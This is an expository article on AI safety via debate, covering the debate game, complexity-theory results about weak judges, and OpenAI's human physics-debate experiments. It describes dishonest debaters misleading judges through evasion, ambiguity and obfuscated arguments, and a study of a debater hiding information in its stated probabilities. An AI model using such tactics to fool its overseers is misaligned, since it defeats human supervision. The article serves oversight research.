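# What a weak judge can and cannot decide by picking the winner of an AI debate

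## The debate game and the judge's one power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a person, who decides which of them won.

Irving and colleagues wanted to solve a problem with training on human feedback. In this method, a person rates what a system has done, and training pushes the system towards whatever earns high ratings. This works for a robot's backflip, which few people could program but anyone can recognise. It fails when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A second system could point out flaws in the answer, but the person may not be able to tell whether those flaws are real, so something has to look for flaws in the criticism, and then in the criticism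 of that criticism. They arrived at debate by following this sequence to its end. Researchers class debate under scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

In AI research, "debate" can also refer to methods in which several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote, with no separate judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge.

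### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

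The judge's choice in step 4 is the verdict. The judge needs a standard for choosing, and Irving and colleagues' sample instruction is to pick whichever agent said the most useful true thing. Each debater chooses the answer it will defend, and no player earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. Many later experiments instead assign sides, so one debater has to argue for the wrong answer.

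The game also differs from competitive debating, where a team loses marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Here a debater can win by refuting one of the other's points and ignoring the rest. Irving and colleagues need this rule to keep debates short, and their holiday example shows how it does so.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

The question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of this and now favours Alice. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins.

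The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because each new statement changes which debater the judge favours.

A full treatment of the question would cover Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers, the time of year, and Hawaii, which is warm and inside the United States. The possible debates form a tree, because each statement allows several replies. With ten possible replies at each turn, six statements allow a million different debates. The judge sees only one, and it can stand for the others only because Alice had every reason to raise the objection to Bali that Bob would find hardest to answer. If that objection fails, the judge can presume that her weaker ones would have failed too. This presumption depends on Alice's skill. If the expedited passport service had been closed that month and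 Alice had failed to find out, the judge would have followed the rules and still picked Bali, where the traveller could not go without a passport.

A debater who switches to a new line of argument loses. If Alice responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska was not the best answer. This rule penalizes a debater who honestly changes her mind, but Irving and colleagues are describing fully trained debaters, and a fully trained Alice would have opened with Hawaii. They compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a novice can count the score at the end.

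### What the judge leaves to others

The judge makes one choice between two options. The judge does not propose a third destination, look up passport waiting times or write the answer the traveller receives. If both debaters overlook Hawaii, the judge cannot choose it.

Some experiments loosen these limits. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the human judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate, which gave them some influence over the evidence. The two candidate answers still came from an existing reading test.

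A verdict can serve two purposes. Someone with a question can hold a debate and accept the winner's answer. A developer can instead hold many debates and use each verdict as a reward that trains the debaters to do more of whatever won. Irving and colleagues intended the second use. Once training is over, the game can stop after step 2, so the system gives its answer without a debate or a judge. To save human time, they would also train a model to predict people's verdicts and have it judge most of the training debates.

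Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), have since trained a model on verdicts in this way, but much of the experimental work tests debaters on single questions without training them on the game. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, treat such results as a proxy because the theory predicts accurate supervision only after training has converged.

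When a debate is used to answer a single question, a wrong verdict produces one wrong answer. In training, the judge's random mistakes tend to average out over many debates, but debaters can learn to cause the mistakes that the judge makes predictably.

### Ways of being weak

A weak judge may lack time, information or ability. A judge who lacks time could work out the answer but has only an hour, while the debaters had the equivalent of months. A judge who lacks information has not seen the relevant material, like the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues, who had never read the story under discussion. A judge who lacks ability could not follow the reasoning even with all the relevant material and unlimited time.

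For this last case, Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a certain lemma. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge can check for its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling and leave open whether people can do it.

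Experimenters have often used an information gap because they can create one easily by hiding a document from the judge. In 2018 they had little alternative, because AI systems were worse than people at most tasks. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, openly describes using debaters with knowledge the judge lacks as stand-ins for debaters with capabilities the judge lacks. The substitution is imperfect because one accurate quotation can close an information gap but does little for a judge who cannot follow the argument built on it. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic questions to the 2024 experiments. On these questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a less capable model.

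Bias is another problem, and more time may not fix it. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias.

The theory of debate mostly models a weak judge as one with limited time, and it takes its terms from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, someone can prove that a round trip fits a mileage limit by producing the route. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power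 of the input's length, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy between debate and complexity classes. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P, and one who checks a single system's answer can answer questions in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that a suitable polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally.

P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE, as Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* explains. Nobody has proved that the larger classes contain anything extra, but most theorists believe they do. The intuition about PSPACE, according to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), is that a computation can reuse memory but not time. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96% (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking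 wine in my kitchen*), just after AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This matters for debate because, if P and PSPACE were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could in principle answer all of these questions without debaters.

### Lying and refuting

In optimal play, each debater uses the strategy that does best against the strongest opponent. Irving and colleagues often refer instead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, because it also covers versions of the game where both debaters speak at once.

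Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, a lying debater has a harder job than an equally able opponent, and will tend to do better by telling the truth. They then hope that both debaters are honest at every equilibrium, and that practical training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. They write that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical matter, and they do not offer it as a theorem about people.

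The informal evidence came from a game in which two people see a photograph and a third, the judge, does not. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, has to explain the green, so he says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green above or below the spot. A lie has to be consistent with the rest of the photograph, and each new claim made to defend it gives the opponent something else to check.

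They also ran one experiment with machines, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six non-black pixels of each digit. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one. When the liar had to name the false digit in advance, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any mistake, that fell to 74.4%. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the liar commit to one false digit.

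Dishonest debaters found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by revealing a black spot where an 8 would have white. The experiment did help honest debaters in one way, because neither side could misreport a pixel, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can make false statements.

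### Consultancy, the usual comparison

An experiment needs a condition without an opponent to show what the opponent contributes. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as that condition. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the expert and then decides. They doubled the expert's length limits so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument and quotation as a round of debate.

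They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method in which people's ratings supply the reward. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training can produce a system that only sounds truthful. Consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

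Consultancy is probably too easy to beat, though. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their 2024 comparison, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant may be artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Both groups therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. A simpler baseline is a judge who gets no help at all. If debate beats consultancy but does no better than the unaided judge, then having an opponent limits the harm a bad adviser can do, but it remains unclear why the judge should use advisers at all.

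### Steering and ratifying

How much someone controls by choosing between two offers can depend on whether the people making the offers know what the chooser wants. In final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for some salary disputes, the player and the club each name a figure, and the arbitrator must pick one of them unaltered. If both sides know what salary the arbitrator considers fair, each has reason to move its offer towards that figure, so the arbitrator can in effect set the salary. If neither side knows, the arbitrator may have to choose between two figures that both seem unfair.

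A verdict steers the outcome when changing the judge's standard changes the outcome in the intended direction. It only ratifies the outcome when what the debaters offer has already fixed it. The first test is to change the judge's standard, keep the debaters' abilities fixed, and see whether the outcome changes as intended. The second is to keep the standard fixed and change the debaters. If the outcome changes in the second test, the debaters were settling at least part of it.

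If the judge in the holiday example can correctly rank any two destinations by warmth, two perfect debaters will both open with the warmest place there is, since anything else would lose to it. If the judge is told to favor the lower price instead, both will open with the cheapest place. Any other pair of perfect debaters would do the same. The judge's rule for picking the winner therefore determines the destination, even though the judge never names one.

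Now suppose the debaters have heard only of Alaska and Bali. The judge still has some control, because switching the standard from warmth to price may reverse the verdict. But two debaters who had heard only of Crete and Lisbon would have sent the traveller somewhere else under the same standard, so the judge can only choose between the two places the debaters offer.

Debaters that understand the judge's standard and can meet it will adapt at once when it changes. Others can learn the standard only from verdicts, so rewards in training are the main way a judge might change the answers debaters give. Irving and colleagues expect the judge's instructions to matter a good deal here, because real debaters will only approximate optimal play. They think these debaters' behavior will depend on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with seeing a flaw exposed. A new standard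 may also change answers in ways the judge didn't intend. For example, a judge who starts rewarding thoroughness may get longer answers that are no more careful.

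## Counting primes with a judge who can test only one number

Irving and colleagues explain their PSPACE theorem with an example about prime numbers. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, even one with hundreds of digits. Three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur proved in 2002 that this problem is in P, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

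Counting all the primes up to some limit is much harder. If the limit has n binary digits, there are about 2ⁿ numbers to check, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly the square root of that many steps. For a limit of 100 binary digits, the algorithm takes about 10¹⁵ steps, while a judge with two good debaters needs about a hundred additions and one primality test.

### Chasing one false prime

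There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She must divide the range in two and state a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

Alice cannot give the true count for both halves, because the true counts add up to 25. She has to put the extra prime somewhere, and here she puts it in the upper half.

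| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 7 in 51–75, 4 in 76–100 |
| 51–75 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 51–63, 3 in 64–75 |
| 51–63 | 3 | 4 | 2 in 51–57, 2 in 58–63 |
| 51–57 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 51–54, 1 in 55–57 |
| 55–57 | 0 | 1 | 0 in 55–56, 1 in 57 |

Alice now has to claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19 and picks Bob. The judge has learned that Alice's answer was wrong but still doesn't know how many primes there are up to 100.

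Alice could have counted 91, which is 7 × 13, as the extra prime, and she would have lost there. If she had said 24, she would have had to deny that some prime is prime. Any false total leads to a false claim about one number, as long as Bob always picks a half with a false count. If Alice says 25 and divides it correctly, no half has a false count, and she will be right about any number Bob takes the judge to. Alice can therefore beat a perfect Bob only by saying 25.

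Bob's choices matter as much as the judge's test. If he picks 1–50 in the first round, Alice can tell the truth from then on, and the debate may end with her saying, correctly, that 47 is prime. The judge then accepts 26 without having made a mistake. Alice can also lose with the right answer if she says 25 but divides it into 14 and 11, because both counts are false and Bob can win by picking either.

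### Adding one reply at a time

Irving and colleagues generalise the example by replacing the primality test with any polynomial-time algorithm H. H takes as input the question q and whatever the debaters have written, and outputs true or false. How much such a judge can decide depends on how many moves the debaters make.

With no debaters, the judge computes H(q), and the questions within reach are those in P. "Is 57 prime?" is one of them.

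With one move by Alice, the judge can answer questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

where ∃x means "there is an x such that". These are the questions in NP. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units, a case that Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* uses to explain P and NP. Alice can prove that a trip of that length exists by submitting his route.

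Whether it is the shortest trip is a harder question, because the answer depends on every other route. Bob's reply deals with this:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

where ∀y means "for every y". Alice wins if she can name a route of 855,597 units such that no route Bob names is shorter. The judge only has to add up two lists of distances. Outside a debate, researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter route existed. In the debate, a perfect Bob's failure to name a shorter route takes the place of that proof.

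Each further move adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob. A fixed number of moves gives one level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the formula becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

and the questions within reach are exactly those in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues need only two lines to prove their theorem. A textbook theorem supplies a formula of this kind for every PSPACE problem, and such a formula already describes a debate. Alice can force a win exactly when it is true.

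The textbook theorem itself rests on the same halving as the prime count. In outline:

1. Take a machine that solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory. A description of its complete state at any moment takes some polynomial number of bits, m, so it has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it ever returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so any answer it gives must come within 2ᵐ steps.
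2. Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting state to "yes" within 2ᵐ steps, and she writes down its state at the halfway point.
3. If her claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false too. Bob picks one, and Alice writes down the state halfway through that.
4. After m rounds they are arguing about a single step, and the judge runs the machine for one step to see who is right.

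A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps therefore takes a hundred rounds to debate. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can find the winner of any such debate by trying one line of play at a time and reusing the memory, so these debates can't decide any problem outside PSPACE.

PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes simulating a deterministic physical system for an exponential number of steps, if the system's state is small enough to write down. If the steps involve randomness, Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob no single step to challenge. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to play that version. They are also unsure how far halving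 extends to ordinary reasoning. It works for primes because the counts for the two halves add up to the total, but different lines of evidence may not combine so simply.

The second debater is useful when some steps of the computation are human judgements. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, if the judge can ask random questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that this theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box, which answers single questions without revealing how it arrives at the answers. They model human judgement as a black box. Shamir's method turns the problem into algebra and tests it at values that don't correspond to any question a person could answer. Halving needs no algebra, so it still works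 when the computation includes human judgements.

### Twenty-three bits from a million gates

A polynomial-time judge may still have a great deal to read. Irving and colleagues had noted that, in theory, a judge who can follow only a few consecutive statements is enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, in the question and transcript combined, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The judge can use the bits already read to choose which to read next. The debaters can write as much as they like.

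The main technique is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to one wrong step. For example, a circuit might have a million gates, each computing a simple function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. Alice says the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's list gives the output gate a value of 1, he can point to that gate instead.

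Bob's number takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge reads those, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit of any size, the bound is log₂(size) + 3.

If the output is wrong, Alice must have written a value for at least one gate that doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob can point to that gate. The judge doesn't need to know whether the gate's two inputs are correct. If Alice wrote that 1 AND 1 makes 0, she loses regardless of the values she wrote for the other gates.

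The debaters could instead work back from the output one gate at a time, narrowing the dispute as Alice and Bob did with the primes. The judge then reads every move, and the bound is the circuit's depth plus one. If the million gates form a circuit 1,000 gates deep, the bound is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination. Cross-examination reduces the judge's reading by having Alice write out a million values.

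Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the technique to the judge. In any debate covered by the PSPACE theorem, a circuit of polynomial size can carry out the judge's procedure for picking the winner. After the debate, Alice writes out that computation gate by gate, and Bob points to a gate. The judge checks only that gate instead of running the whole procedure. If the procedure takes nᶜ gates for a question of n bits, the judge reads c × log n + 3 bits.

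Their main theorem is that the problems a judge can settle by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length string of advice, which can depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. To show that every problem such a judge can settle is in PSPACE/poly, the proof counts the places the judge could look. A judge who reads a × log n bits can reach only about nᵃ different places across all possible values of those bits. The debaters can leave out every round that the judge could never look at, and the judge's whole plan for where to look fits into the advice.

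No method can do much better. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads k bits can reach at most 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which takes at least log n bits. Random spot checks hardly help, because even a judge who may err a third of the time needs log n − 3 bits. No one has shown that a particular problem in NP needs much more than log n. A proof that one needs log n + 6 bits would also show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

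They say that in practice the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That is closer to the minimum than to the number the theorem guarantees. If the judge's procedure takes n³ gates, where n is the length of the question in bits, the judge reads 63 bits. That is still very little, but Alice has to write down 10¹⁸ values first.

The word "cross-examination" also has an older meaning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes it as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a proposition is true. The opponent must answer without knowing why the question matters, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit the argument. In theory, this expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially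 long. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues combines the two ideas. Its definition has the debaters question independent copies of each other, and in one of its protocols Alice writes out the computation and Bob points to a mistake.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems about PSPACE and PSPACE/poly assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To defend a count of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, Alice has to know the exact count for every range Bob might pick, and to attack a false count, Bob has to know which half is wrong. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post comparing several oversight methods, distinguishes trusting an answer from verifying it. Someone who knows that the debaters play optimally can trust their answers to any problem in PSPACE, but without that knowledge they can rely only on what a polynomial-time judge can verify, which is NP.

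One commenter on the post said that a safety argument that assumes optimal play doesn't cover the systems people will build, because nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, and so nobody can build optimal debaters for these problems. Another replied that trained models are never optimal, but it is still useful to know what they would do if they were. The second commenter also doubted that P is a good description of what people can do, since a person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete (as hard as any in NP), but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

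Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, share the first commenter's doubt. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system appears to solve such a problem, they suspect it has learned something about the cases that come up in practice. They also point out that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

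These objections weaken the guarantee for exponentially long computations more than they weaken the idea of cross-examination. An ordinary computer can evaluate a million gates, and a second one can find the gate where the first went wrong. For computations of that size, the debaters need only more time than the judge has. The difficulty starts when an argument is too large for either debater to check, because it may contain a flaw that neither can find.

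The judge must also get the last step right. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 57 is prime and is right about every other number up to 100. Alice can claim there are 26 primes instead of 25, count 57 as the extra one, and win. The judge's 99% accuracy on single numbers doesn't help, because Alice chooses where the debate ends. The same holds for any judge who errs predictably. Wrong verdicts can also mislead debaters who learn from them. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on the order of d × k if k verdicts are wrong.

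Finally, the question and the rules have to be precise and fixed before the debate starts. Suppose the rules let Alice divide 1–100 into 1–53 and 53–100. The first range has 16 primes and the second has 10, so she can defend a total of 26, which counts 53 twice, without saying anything false about either range. The judge's procedure is also part of the rules, and it has to suit the problem. The PSPACE theorem guarantees a suitable judge for each problem, but it doesn't guarantee that one particular person could judge them all.

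The debaters have to know that procedure as well. Lechner and colleagues study a model in which the debaters know only a set of procedures the judge might be using, and learn more from each verdict. For some problems, debaters who cooperate learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but debaters who oppose each other never do. Cross-examining the judge's own procedure requires even more, because Alice has to write it out gate by gate. Nobody can do that for a person, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges with hidden workings among their open problems.

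### Who picks the number

Suppose the judge tests for square numbers instead of primes. Under the same rules, a perfect Alice will say 10, because there are ten squares up to 100. As in the holiday example, the judge's standard determines the outcome under optimal play, though here the judge can apply it to only one number.

The debaters decide which number the judge tests. When Alice lies, it is mostly her choice, because she chooses where to hide the error. When she tells the truth, Bob decides, and he can pick any number because he loses whichever he picks. With primes, it doesn't matter which fact the judge sees.

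Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that it can matter elsewhere. They analyse a protocol in which Alice states a probability at each step and the judge overlooks small errors. By moving her numbers slightly up or down, she can pass the judge information about something unrelated to the question and still win about as often. Each round carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent look for a consistent bias in her numbers over a run of rounds, which limits this method but doesn't rule out others. The result is mathematical, and they did not test whether the information would change what a person believes. In a debate in ordinary language, Alice would have more ways to do this, because she could also choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and which to put first.

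## Physics debates in which nobody could find the flaw

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so one of them can find any flaw in an argument. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and Irving began testing the game with people, who have no such power. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months, and *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports where the work stood in December 2020.

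Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of someone who did not. One defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout. The other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a grasp of concepts more than calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that much water.)

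The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the transcript. They had first planned to show large numbers of transcripts to crowdworkers and test whether debate beat a single explanation. The crowdworkers rushed, but the results were still unreliable with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. The team decided that the rules gave honest debaters too little advantage. Later judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected careful readers who still needed the debaters' help.

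### A new rule for each trick

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and dishonest debaters often got away with evasion. In one debate about melting ice, the honest side asked whether an answer would still hold if the ice varied in density. The other side stalled by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of its own. A judge who doesn't know the physics can't easily tell which unanswered question matters.

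The team responded with structured rounds. Each debater supports an answer with two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then objects to the opponent's claims. One disputed objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, much as Bob narrowed the dispute over the false prime to 57. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Splitting an argument into claims made it easier for a dishonest debater to mislead in another way, by making several claims that were each true but misleading together. An opponent who had to attack one of them would find nothing wrong with it. The team therefore added to every round the question of which answer was better given these claims, and an honest debater could choose to argue about that instead.

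Ambiguous arguments were harder to answer. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg sinks lower in the water and its displacement increases", so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater could claim to have used the other meaning. The honest debater usually needed more than 250 characters to explain this.

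The fix was cross-examination. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved just after the disputed statement and before either half was attacked, which meaning it intends. If the copy picks one meaning, the honest debater attacks the half that this meaning makes false. If its answer varies, the honest debater asks several copies and shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team proposed replaying the debate from the disputed statement, or questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

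The saved copies also let cross-examination extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where a proof may be exponentially long. In the halving proof for PSPACE, Alice writes down the machine's complete state at the halfway point. If that state is exponentially large, she can only describe it loosely, and she could later change what her description means. With cross-examination, Bob instead asks a copy of her for one bit of the state at one moment. Since the copies can't confer, they must all answer from the same fixed record or risk contradicting each other. Bob has to be able to predict their answers, so the team had in mind two debaters that are copies of a single model.

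Someone also has to choose which dispute the next round takes up. A judge who doesn't know the subject would be guessing. If the rules let a randomly selected debater choose, the dishonest one can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. Barnes explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points for several rounds and regain them by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who faces a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

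Probabilities had to be scored differently. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the outcome, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome gave for one over the other, which amounts to comparing the logarithms of their stated probabilities. The exaggerator then gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the exaggerator gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

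Another rule covered claims that can't both be true. Bob may know that A or B is false without knowing which. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. The rules let him say instead that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

By August 2020, the team was describing its rules as somewhat complicated. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, it asked outsiders to attack the rules and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

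### An argument too large for either debater

None of these rules helps if the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. The team ran into this problem in 2019, in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that without friction the two must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle (faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure) to argue that one pipe squirts farther. When she switched back to the honest side, she couldn't say what was wrong with that argument.

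A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the judge would then be weighing two whole arguments about unfamiliar physics, and debate was supposed to replace that task with checking one small claim.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and at least one flawed step, but neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that real debaters might not be able to compute the best play. Barnes and Christiano further observed that a dishonest debater in an ordinary-language debate could often construct an obfuscated argument on purpose.

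Formal logic gives a simple recipe for an argument whose flaw is hard to find. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater can tell. She argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, because F is false. If A is false, it does imply F, because in logic a false statement implies anything. Bob can follow all of this and still not know which claim to attack. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using new propositions, and has four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

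Bob can now only search at random. In an argument of 1,000 steps with one bad step, checking 10 steps at random finds it 1% of the time. A 90% chance of finding it takes 900 checks, and the judge could read almost the whole argument without any debaters in that many checks.

### Factoring RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. The question is whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above X, choosing X so that each claim seems equally likely to be the false one.

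Bob can prove that RSA-2048 is not prime, because fast primality tests don't need to find a factor. So he knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false. To know which one, he would have to know which side of X a factor is on. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times.

The example works as described only if both claims in Alice's first split are about possible factors below the number's square root, where there is exactly one to find. The smaller of the two primes lies below the square root and the larger lies above it. If Alice's claims cover the whole range, the first split is easy, because Bob can pick the claim whose range contains the square root, which is certain to be false. That range includes the larger prime if X is below the square root, and the smaller prime if X is above it.

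Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's argument, which rests on a proof that the primality test never makes a mistake. She can say that this proof has an error somewhere but that she doesn't know where. Each debater now says that their own argument is sound and that the other's has an error at some unknown point. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, Bob's will all be correct, and Alice's almost certainly will be too.

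The judge needs a default for such cases. Under the team's rules at the time, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, so Alice could win with a false answer. If the judge instead rejects any argument that the opponent insists is flawed somewhere, Bob can lose with a true answer. The choice of default can change who wins, but neither default reliably favours the right answer.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this particular debate would go wrong, because the two arguments look different. Bob could probably convince the judge that an error in a fairly short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. The judge would then count Alice's failure to find an error in favour of Bob's proof, but would learn little about her claims from his failure to find a factor. A judge could also learn to reject arguments like hers on sight.

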